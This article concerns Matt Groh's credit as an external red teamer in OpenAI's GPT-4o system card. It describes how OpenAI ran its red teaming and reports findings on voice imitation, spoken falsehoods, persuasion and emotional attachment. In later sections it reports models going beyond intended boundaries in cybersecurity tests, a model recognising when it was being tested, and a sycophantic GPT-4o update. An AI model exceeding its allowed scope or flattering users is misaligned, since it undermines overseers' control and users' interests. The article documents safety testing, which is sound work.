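# Matt Groh as an external red teamer of OpenAI's GPT-4o

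## What the GPT-4o system card says about Matt Groh

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, lists "Matt Groh" among 97 names under the heading "Red Teamers" near the end. This is very probably Matthew Groh, an assistant professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management who studies, among other things, how well people can tell real recordings from machine-made ones. OpenAI lists the name without an employer, a field, or an account of what he tested or found.

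OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. The model accepts any mix of text, audio, images and video, and it can answer in text, audio or images. A single neural network does all of this, so the model can take in speech and produce speech directly. OpenAI measured an average delay of 320 milliseconds before a spoken reply, close to the gap people leave in conversation. It focused much of its safety work on the risks of this voice ability.

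A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, known risks and safeguards. The GPT-4o system card is 33 pages long, and OpenAI presented it partly as a way to keep its voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House.

Red teaming means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful, unwanted or unexpected behaviour so that its developer can respond. OpenAI's post *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024) describes it as a structured search for a new system's risks, by people or by AI, and cites the outside experts who tested OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 as an early example. OpenAI credits Groh as an external red teamer, someone outside the developer's staff who takes part in such testing, usually because of expertise in some field.

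### The wording of the credit

The system card lists the outside testers on page 28, after the credits for OpenAI's own staff and just before the references. The staff credits name leads for specific areas, such as Troy Peterson for red teaming, Saachi Jain for audio safety and Phil Tillet for kernels, and have separate groups for the people who did the legal work, the demonstrations and the pricing. The outside testers are listed in a single paragraph in alphabetical order by first name, so Groh's position, sixtieth, between Mateusz Garncarek and Maureen Robinson, doesn't show how much he did.

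The testing ran from early March to late June 2024, in four phases with different versions of the model. The list doesn't show which phases or tasks each person worked on, or for how many hours.

In introducing the list, OpenAI likewise thanks the testers as a group for helping at early stages of development, and credits them with having "informed our risk assessments as well as the System Card output". Earlier in the card, the company says that data from red teamers led it to build several quantitative evaluations, and that it sometimes reused the data to check whether a safeguard worked across different voices. The group therefore affected the published results, but there is no way to trace any one result to Groh.

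Even when OpenAI reports a single tester's finding, it does not name the tester. The web version of its *GPT-4o System Card* quotes "one of our red teamers" on the model's grasp of research-level quantum physics. The subject suggests a physicist, and the list contains more than one plausible candidate.

After the thanks, OpenAI writes that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies". Nearly the same sentence appears in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) and *o3-mini System Card* (2025), so it looks like standard wording that the company attaches to every such list. The credit therefore doesn't mean that Groh vouched for the model or agreed that it was ready for release, and the disclaimer doesn't mean that he had objections.

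### How complete the list is

OpenAI says in the body of the card that it worked with "more than 100" external red teamers, but only 97 names appear under the heading, so at least four people are missing. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may have counted the ten people listed separately under "Uhura Evals" for their work on a new reading-comprehension test in African languages. That would bring the total to 107, although writing a language test is a different job from probing a model for harm. OpenAI may also have counted staff of the outside organisations that it credits separately. Some testers may have preferred not to be listed. One entry reads only "Alexa W", which suggests that people had some say in how their names appeared.

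There is also evidence that the card omits at least one organisation. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, which draws on interviews with four people who had tested OpenAI's models, reports that the firm Haize Labs helped red team GPT-4o. The firm's chief executive, Leonard Tang, says in the article that OpenAI paid for its red-teaming work. The GPT-4o card does not name Haize Labs, though OpenAI credited the firm four months later in the card for o1. The timing may explain the omission, since outside testing of GPT-4o's developer interface was still going on when OpenAI published the GPT-4o card in August.

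These gaps matter little for Groh. They show that a person or firm could test GPT-4o and go unlisted, but it is much harder to imagine OpenAI listing someone who never tested the model. His credit is therefore good evidence that he took part.

The card names three organisations: METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in them; and the security company Virtue AI. It describes the work of the first two. METR ran an agent built on GPT-4o through 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and compared its performance with that of people working under time limits. METR also published a full report of its own. Apollo Research gave the model 14 tasks that tested its ability to reason about itself and about others, and judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning covert action against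 its developers' intentions. The card credits Virtue AI, like Groh, without describing what it did.

### Groh's career

Groh earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Middlebury College in 2010, with minors in mathematics and Arabic, and then a master's degree (2019) and a doctorate (2023) in media arts and sciences from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the Kellogg School of Management's faculty profile, *Matthew Groh*, he has been an assistant professor of management and organizations since 2023 and has held a courtesy appointment in computer science since 2024. The school describes his research as the study of AI adoption and of how people and AI work together to detect deepfakes, diagnose disease and communicate with empathy. A deepfake is a machine-made or machine-altered image, recording or video that shows a person saying or doing something they never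 said or did.

These interests go back to his time as a student at MIT, where he worked in the Media Lab's Affective Computing group, which studies computing that deals with human emotion. Dana Center's *In Conversation*, an interview feature from a neuroscience and society centre, described him during those years as a computational social scientist who asks how a machine's prediction about a photograph, such as whether it is real or engineered, changes what people decide about it. He also taught a sold-out class called "Make A Fake" at the MIT Museum as part of the centre's planning stage. MIT Media Lab's *Matthew Groh*, its page about him as a former member, includes a 2024 paper on how people detect deepfakes of political speeches and another on AI assistance for doctors diagnosing skin disease.

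Groh teaches managers about AI and runs Northwestern's Human-AI Collaboration Lab, which builds AI systems and uses large online experiments to test whether they help people solve hard problems.

### Whether the name is his

OpenAI never connects the Matt Groh on its list with Northwestern. Identifying him as the Northwestern researcher is an inference from the form of the name and the match between that researcher's work and the testing.

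Formal pages give Groh's first name as "Matthew", as do the headings of his profiles at Kellogg School of Management and in *Matthew Groh*, Kellogg Insight's collection of articles about his research. But the text of the Kellogg profile begins with "Matt Groh", and the Dana Center used "Matt" when he was still a doctoral candidate. OpenAI's lists might also be expected to use a short form, since their names don't follow any official pattern. For example, the tester listed as M. Alexandra García Pérez in the GPT-4o card seems to be the Alexandra García Pérez of the o1 card and the Alexandra García of the o3-mini card.

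OpenAI had its testers look at misinformation and disinformation, fraud and impersonation, the model's reading of emotions, and users' tendency to treat the model as a person. A deepfake researcher with a doctorate from an affective computing group would be a natural recruit for any of these. It would be a considerable coincidence if OpenAI had recruited a different Matt Groh for some other expertise. Still, people do share names, and the rest of the card contains nothing else that links the tester to him. Its 60 references include one work close to his own, *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023) by K. T. Mai and colleagues, but none that lists Groh as an author.

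A footnote comes nearest to describing the testers' backgrounds. OpenAI lists in it 26 fields of expertise that the testers reported for themselves:

- **Natural and technical sciences:** physics, chemistry, biology, computer science, cybersecurity, steganography (the hiding of messages inside other data) and biometrics.
- **The study of people and societies:** psychology, cognitive science, sociology, anthropology, economics, political science, languages and linguistics, and human-computer interaction.
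- **Professions and public services:** law, finance, healthcare and education.
- **Particular risks and concerns:** persuasion, mis/disinformation, political use, privacy, child safety, fairness and bias, and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

Six of these lie close to Groh's research: cognitive science, psychology, human-computer interaction, persuasion, mis/disinformation and political use. A looser match could count nine, adding computer science, in which he holds an appointment, economics, the subject of his first degree, and healthcare, which could cover his work on diagnosis. This overlap gives only limited support to the identification, because the fields are so broad that most academics who study technology and society could claim several of them. OpenAI does not match fields to names, and it introduces the list with "including", so the list may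 be incomplete.

Knowing which field Groh listed would also not show what he did as a red teamer. OpenAI asked its red teamers to explore what the model could do, look for new kinds of risk and stress-test its safeguards. An expert on disinformation could easily have spent the time on accents or on the model's refusals.

### Groh's own pages and later system cards

Neither Groh's profile at Kellogg School of Management nor the front page of the Human-AI Collaboration Lab mentions OpenAI or red teaming. The profile covers his posts, degrees, courses, a teaching award and the journals that have published him. The acknowledgements on the lab's front page list the US Department of Defense, Northwestern Medicine and a company called VeryAI among the sources of its grants and gifts, but not OpenAI.

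The omission is little evidence that Groh did not test GPT-4o, because neither page has a place for outside consulting or short-term service, and a laboratory's list of funders would not normally include a fee paid to an individual tester. He may also have a contractual reason for saying little. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI usually asks its red teamers to sign nondisclosure agreements covering certain specifics of the weaknesses they observe, and two of the testers who spoke to the outlet asked for anonymity because of theirs. Most testers are also paid, though some decline payment. The article does not mention Groh, so whether he signed such an agreement or took a fee is unknown.

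Groh is not named in the acknowledgements for o1 or o3-mini, two of OpenAI's next models. OpenAI thanked 45 individual red teamers in the o1 card, 17 of whom had also tested GPT-4o. It thanked 31 for o3-mini, about half of whom had tested GPT-4o. Together, the two lists include roughly a quarter of the 97 people thanked for GPT-4o in August 2024. Groh may be absent because o1 and o3-mini were built for step-by-step reasoning and lacked GPT-4o's voice, so a specialist in synthetic speech and video had less to offer. The lists are not evidence of whether he tested anything for OpenAI before GPT-4o.

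## How OpenAI ran its external testing

The closest thing to a description of Groh's job is OpenAI's general account of how it runs such tests, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The white paper is dated November 2024, about five months after the GPT-4o testers finished. It uses GPT-4o as one of several examples, so the GPT-4o testing may have differed in its details from the usual practice the paper describes.

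OpenAI gives four reasons for bringing in outside testers. They can discover risks that come with new abilities, such as GPT-4o's rare, unintended imitations of a user's voice. They can also look for ways around existing safeguards. Testers of DALL·E did this with sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before release. Some testers know things about subjects such as regional politics, law or medicine that OpenAI's staff may not. And because they work outside the company, their involvement can make the results more credible.

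### From a threat model to an automated test

A red-teaming campaign begins with a threat model, which is an account of what could go wrong, who might cause it and who would suffer. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, since they see the early test results and know what the model can probably do. They then choose testers to suit those priorities. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. Misleading pictures and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL·E 3. Testers receive some opening questions for each area, which they can refine or widen. On elections, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking how a model could help someone write campaign material, choose which voters to target or forecast public opinion.

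OpenAI then chooses which version of the model to give testers. A version without safeguards reveals the underlying risks early enough to address them, but it is harder to use and behaves differently from the finished product. Once some safeguards are in place, testers can look for gaps in them, though parts of the final system may still be missing. Testing a released product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public is already using it.

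OpenAI gives testers a description of the model, guidance on the interface and the priority risks, and instructions for recording their findings. It keeps the instructions loose when it wants to discover unfamiliar risks. For more structured work, it may set the topics, threats and report format in advance. The interface also affects what testers find. A consumer app encourages ordinary conversation, while a programming interface lets technically skilled testers send requests in bulk. OpenAI also has feedback platforms that show several answers side by side.

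A typical report contains the tester's prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem and a severity rating with reasons. OpenAI's staff compare these reports with company policy. If no policy covers an example, they decide whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour they want from the model. OpenAI therefore decides what counts as a failure, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the testers and OpenAI may disagree.

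Finally, OpenAI turns some of the reports into automated tests that it can rerun on later versions. Testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' own, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused each forbidden request or rewrote it acceptably before producing an image.

### How OpenAI recruited testers

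OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network in September 2023, about six months before the GPT-4o testing began. In its call for applications, OpenAI (2023) described a standing group of experts it could consult throughout a model's development, instead of recruiting new ones before each major release. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. The company wanted expertise in a relevant field, no conflicts of interest, a range of countries and backgrounds, and fluency in more than one language. Applicants did not need experience with AI.

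Members of the network could give as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI did not promise to involve them in every project. It offered to pay for time spent on testing and required a nondisclosure agreement for this work. Members could still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned that details of its projects might stay confidential indefinitely.

The call lists 26 fields of interest, and the GPT-4o card's footnote on the testers' "self-reported" expertise lists the same 26 in the same order. OpenAI may have asked testers to choose from the old list, or it may have copied the list itself. Either way, the footnote is weaker evidence of the testers' backgrounds than it appears. The match also suggests that OpenAI drew on the network for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that Groh was a member. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported when the network launched that members would remain anonymous, and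 Ahmad and colleagues describe other sources of testers, including academic groups and specialist companies.

### The GPT-4o campaign

The testers in the March-to-June campaign spoke 45 languages between them and represented 29 countries. OpenAI divides the campaign into four phases:

| Phase | Testers | Versions tested | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
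| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final release candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple exchanges in real time |

During the first three phases, testers used an internal OpenAI tool. In phase 4 they spoke to the model through Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, as a customer would, and compared candidate models. This sequence follows the logic of the white paper, with a few people exploring an unfinished model and a larger group later checking the safeguards on something close to the product.

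The four groups add up to 170, but many testers probably took part in more than one phase, since the card gives the total only as "more than 100". OpenAI doesn't say how many did. A 2024 OpenAI safety update gives a lower total, more than 70, perhaps because the company wrote it before everyone had joined.

Based on the phase counts, at most 40 different people worked on phases 1 and 2, so at least 57 of the 97 named testers saw only the later versions. Groh was therefore more likely than not in that group, which tested a model that already had safeguards and could hold a longer conversation. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI assigned people with particular expertise in mind.

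Testers examined the voice and disinformation risks closest to Groh's field, but also violence, self-harm, bias, copyright, private information, the identification of people and places, and the model's abilities in natural science. OpenAI used some of their findings to generate further test data, and graded the model's responses by hand, with automatic graders, or both. In a later submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company gave this campaign as its example of red teaming in practice.

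### Testers' accounts

One of the four testers Sherwood News interviewed described trying five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months, with a new version every few weeks and specific functions to test on each. If this account is right, at least one of the four phases involved more than one version. The account also suggests that OpenAI gave the tester fairly definite tasks, even though the card emphasises exploration.

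Most interviewees thought OpenAI took safety seriously, listened to their feedback and made changes to address the problems they found. They had time to run their tests, but the process was hectic. One tester of the earlier GPT-4 described the OpenAI team as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work".

Nathan Labenz, an AI researcher and company founder, also tested GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o. OpenAI's instructions encouraged him to explore beyond existing uses. In one of his tests, the model proposed assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. Labenz compared that early version to a car without seat belts, which would be dangerous on the road but wasn't on the road yet.

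Four accounts are too few to represent more than a hundred testers, and the people OpenAI paid may have held back criticism in the hope of more work. But two of them spoke anonymously, which left them freer to complain. The accounts show what the work could be like, though Groh's part may have been shorter or much narrower, and there is no evidence of whether he thought OpenAI listened to him.

### Criticisms and OpenAI's replies

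OpenAI chooses the testers, pays most of them and sets the initial scope, so critics question how independent the results can be. Leonard Tang of Haize Labs told Sherwood News that models need a third-party tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest", although OpenAI paid his firm for its testing. Labenz expected a truly independent organisation to take over the testing eventually.

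In its 2023 call, OpenAI describes the network as a complement to third-party audits and other outside oversight. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it never makes payment to outside assessors depend on their results. This is a reasonable protection against bought findings, but OpenAI still controls whom it invites.

Secrecy makes that control harder for outsiders to check. In the same 2025 post, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with third-party assessors. One lets them publish non-commercial research with OpenAI's prior written approval, and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and cites reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular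 published after such reviews. Nothing shows that individual GPT-4o testers signed the same terms in 2024. If they did, they would have needed permission to describe how an unreleased version behaved.

Red teaming began in military planning as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the AI industry has reduced it to a search for flaws in models it has already built. They want red teaming to start when a system is first proposed, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired. They also point out that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging a red-teaming exercise. They warn that without a process for tracking problems and verifying the fixes, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

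Part of this criticism applies to GPT-4o's testing. Outside testers joined only once there was a model to try, and the card sets no standard for how much testing is enough. But phase 4 examined the model inside a real app, and the campaign's 45 languages set it apart from the English-only testing that Majumdar and colleagues criticize. Testers also reported that OpenAI made changes in response to their feedback, which counts against the view that the testing was only for show.

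OpenAI's own staff share the critics' concern about the standard for release. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. For GPT-4o, OpenAI set its own threshold. In its 2024 safety update, the company promised not to release a model rated above "medium" risk under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for rating severe risks, until safeguards brought the rating back down. Sherwood News noted that no federal law governed such testing. Testers could report serious problems, but nothing in the published process gave them the power to delay a release.

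Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teaming results become outdated, because developers keep changing their models and a problem found in one version may be absent from the next, or worse in it. Heather Frase of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, tested GPT-4's potential to help criminals. She later told the *Financial Times* that systems behave differently once people use them in the real world, and she called for a public ledger of incidents. Anything Groh found in 2024 would likewise apply to the versions he saw, under test conditions.

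Other concerns in the white paper include cost, the psychological effect of disturbing material, and the danger that a newly discovered method of misuse will spread. Seeing a model early may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, judging whether an answer is dangerous takes more expertise. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay, informed consent and strict control of sensitive findings, and they expect automated testing to take over some of the work.

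### Changes since 2024

OpenAI has since named specialist organisations as partners in checking key risks. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed the US and UK government AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and cited its reasoning model o3 as an example.

OpenAI has also narrowed its use of the term "red teaming". In its 2025 post, it uses the term only for detailed attempts to stress-test safeguards and to gather data for evaluations. It uses "subject-matter expert probing" for work in which specialists try a model on realistic problems from their own field and rate its answers. For GPT-5, biology experts devised their own scenarios and judged how much the model would help a novice. The GPT-4o testers did both kinds of work, and OpenAI called them all red teamers. If OpenAI recruited Groh to explore what synthetic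 speech could do, it might now call him a subject-matter expert.

Individuals can still take part. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to try its next models, alongside its existing network. The *Bio bug bounty*, a 2026 programme for outside testers of biological safeguards, accepts applications on a rolling basis and requires a nondisclosure agreement.

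OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows how specialised external testing has become. Four private red-teaming organisations searched for ways around the model's safeguards, with an interface that showed which stage of the system had blocked a request. None found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. More explicit limits reduced this to 2 of 500.

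Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI published that caveat, but the GPT-4o card does not present any individual tester's doubts as clearly.

OpenAI has also automated more of its testing. When it released the white paper in 2024, it described a way to train one model to attack another, rewarding attacks that succeeded and differed from earlier ones. One part of the automated testing for Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time. More capable models have also made outside testing riskier. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in evaluations by two outside partners. At one of them, Irregular, a configuration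 error gave the models access to the public internet during a test that should have been isolated.

Governments now set some requirements for AI developers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The company still decides for itself whether to release a model. Astra reached the Preparedness Framework's highest rating for cybersecurity, "critical", and OpenAI released it after its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

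## What the tests found about voice, false information and attachment

Several of OpenAI's published results on GPT-4o's voice are closely related to Groh's research on synthetic media (images, audio or video that a machine has made or altered). As elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does not name a tester for any of these results.

### Imitating the user's voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, which OpenAI published on the web version of the card, the model blurts out "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice much like the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages, which users produce when they cough or talk to the model in a noisy car. One plausible explanation is that the model, given an almost empty turn, continues the user's side of the conversation instead of replying.

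Deliberate imitation would be more dangerous, because if users could upload a clip of someone and have GPT-4o speak in that person's voice, they could commit fraud or spread false statements. OpenAI therefore trained the model to use only a few preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model produces it and stops the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset.

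In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every real deviation from the preset voice, both in English and in other languages (a recall of 1.0). In English, 96% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96), compared with 95% in other languages.

Precision depends partly on how common deviations are in the test, and OpenAI doesn't give that share. If half of the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 would imply false alarms in about 4% of normal conversations. At that rate, most alarms in everyday use would be false, because deviations are rare there. False alarms would annoy users but wouldn't let more imitations through. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may disconnect more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English. It used the red teamers' recordings, which included several languages, to discover that the classifier worked unevenly across languages.

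OpenAI ran these tests internally and doesn't say how many recordings it used. The test set included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. OpenAI says the system caught every "meaningful" deviation but doesn't define the word. It also doesn't report whether a listener would mistake an imitation for the real person, which matters a lot for fraud.

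### Identifying and judging speakers

A model that recognises voices could name a private person from a recording or help someone with surveillance. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, but still to answer when the words reveal the speaker. It should also recognise famous quotations, naming Abraham Lincoln when anyone reads out "four score and seven years ago", but it should refuse to name a celebrity who says a random sentence.

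The released model correctly refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% in an early version. It correctly answered 83% of permitted requests, up from 70%. Its errors on permitted requests are mostly an inconvenience, but failing to refuse the other 2% of prohibited requests could expose someone's identity.

The model might also guess at things that a voice can't reveal, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion or politics. OpenAI trained it to refuse these questions. Accent and nationality can plausibly be heard in a recording, so the model may answer questions about them, but only if it hedges, as in "they sound like they have a British accent". The score for safe behaviour rose from 0.60 to 0.84. It combines both types of question, so the remaining failures could include guesses about religion as well as overconfident answers about accents.

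OpenAI made much of its test audio with text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud. This let it reuse existing written tests, but real users mumble, interrupt and talk over background noise. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards. It also checked safety behaviour across 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no variation.

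OpenAI also concluded that the model's refusals of harmful written requests carried over well to speech. The model's spoken answers avoided unsafe content 93% of the time according to the PDF of the card, and 100% of the time according to the web page. In both versions, OpenAI scored only the words of the answers, which can show that a model repeated a falsehood but not how convincing it sounded.

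### Spoken falsehoods

Red teamers got GPT-4o to say false information aloud by asking it to repeat what they said, and they also got it to produce conspiracy theories. Earlier GPT models had the same weakness in text. The testers worried that speech would make the falsehoods more persuasive or harmful, especially if a user told the model to sound emotional or emphatic. OpenAI lists this among the problems whose safeguards were "nascent or still in development". The company's usage policies banned deliberate deception, and it relied partly on monitoring to enforce them.

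Voice products still had this weakness in 2026. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), an audit for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ with 20 false claims about health, politics and world news. The auditors presented each claim in a neutral question, a leading question and a request for a radio script (The Decoder, *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*). ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated the falsehood in 5% of the neutral tests and about half of the script requests, while Alexa+ repeated none of the claims.

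The audit shows how easily someone could produce such audio. It doesn't show how many listeners would believe it.

### How persuasive the voice was

OpenAI had tested persuasion before it released the card, because persuasion was then one of the four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not competitive. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences had moved, and surveyed them again a week later. The web version gives the size of each effect:

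| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| AI conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |

The AI clips had 78% of the immediate effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. Most of the effect was gone within a week for both AI and human speakers.

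OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as marginally medium risk. In the text study, GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. The voice and text studies used different methods, so the ratings don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech.

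The voice study doesn't settle the testers' worry either. Researchers could test whether speech makes a falsehood more believable by giving some people a false claim in writing and others the same claim in a machine's voice, then asking both groups whether it was true. OpenAI instead compared an AI speaker with a human speaker and measured party preference. It doesn't report whether the clips contained false claims or whether the model spoke emotively. Even a voice with 78% of a human's effect could be useful to a propagandist if it costs far less than hiring speakers.

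AI has since become more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first released in June and revised in November) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Each participant exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human without being told which. On British policy questions, the AI models, which included a version of GPT-4o, were more persuasive than championship debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people. The models moved opinions 5.9 points further than the canvassers did on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

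Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was about as persuasive as debaters who had practised with a coaching tool. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

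The finding about accuracy adds support to the testers' worry. But a voice model can't deliver claims as fast as a chatbot can write them, since 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud. AI's advantage may be smaller in speech as a result, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle how people and AI would compare there. There is little direct evidence. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people spoke with an AI persuader and changed their opinions more than people in control conversations did. Those 24 people also saw a transcript as they talked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the words.

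### Emotional attachment

In early testing, some people spoke to GPT-4o in ways that suggested a bond with it. OpenAI quotes one as saying, "This is our last day together". It considered such remarks harmless in themselves but thought a humanlike voice might lead people to trust the model too much or to need less human company. Needing less company might help lonely users but damage healthy relationships. OpenAI had not measured this risk in August 2024 and promised further research.

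For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built automatic classifiers to find signs of emotional involvement in conversations, drawing partly on data from the GPT-4o red teaming. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. People may choose voice because they want a more personal conversation, so the difference doesn't show that voice creates attachment.

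In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Groh, a former member of the Media Lab, did not co-write the paper. For the same amount of daily use, voice users ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. These benefits faded with heavy use, and people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent whichever version they had. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

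When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its release checks still did not cover emotional reliance. The update made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

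The update's results on OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were employees, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to give testers' impressions more weight, even when its measurements looked good. Its account doesn't mention any outside red teaming of the update.

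Some users were attached enough to GPT-4o to resist losing it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong objections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Users told the company that they preferred the model's warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move their work to other models. OpenAI (2026) said it had used this feedback to shape the personality of later models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers.

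## Groh's experiments on how people judge synthetic media

Groh's experiments bear on a question OpenAI left open, whether listeners would mistake GPT-4o's voice imitations for the real person. His most relevant work on this is *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, which he, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. It reports five preregistered experiments with 2,215 paid participants.

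### Fabricated political speeches

People tend to trust video more than text, so a fabricated speech might fool more people as a video than as a transcript. But video and sound also give viewers more chances to notice signs that the speech is fake.

To find out which effect is stronger, Groh and colleagues used 32 short clips of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them real. For each fake, they wrote a speech, had a professional voice actor record it, and used software to match the politician's lip movements in real footage to the recording. Some speeches fitted the politician's known views and others clashed with them, so participants couldn't judge a clip by its politics alone.

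In the first experiment, 501 people judged the speeches in seven formats. They knew that half were fake, and they learned the right answer after each one. They judged 57% of transcripts correctly (guessing would give 50%), 64% of silent videos, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound, so hearing the speaker helped much more than seeing them. Another 41,313 people found the experiment online and did it unpaid. They also did best on video with sound, but they judged only 43% of transcripts correctly, which is below chance.

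All these fakes had a human impressionist's voice. For the second experiment, the researchers improved the pictures and made two versions of each fake, one with an actor's voice and one with text-to-speech software trained on the president's voice. This time they didn't tell the 302 participants how many clips were fake, or give any answers until the end. Participants caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a cloned voice. They also wrongly called 14% of the real speeches fake.

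The size of the effect varied a lot between speeches. When the researchers compared the two versions of each speech separately, the cloned voice was reliably harder to detect in only 5 of 16 cases. The most successful fake used a clone of Trump's voice to talk about his respect for women.

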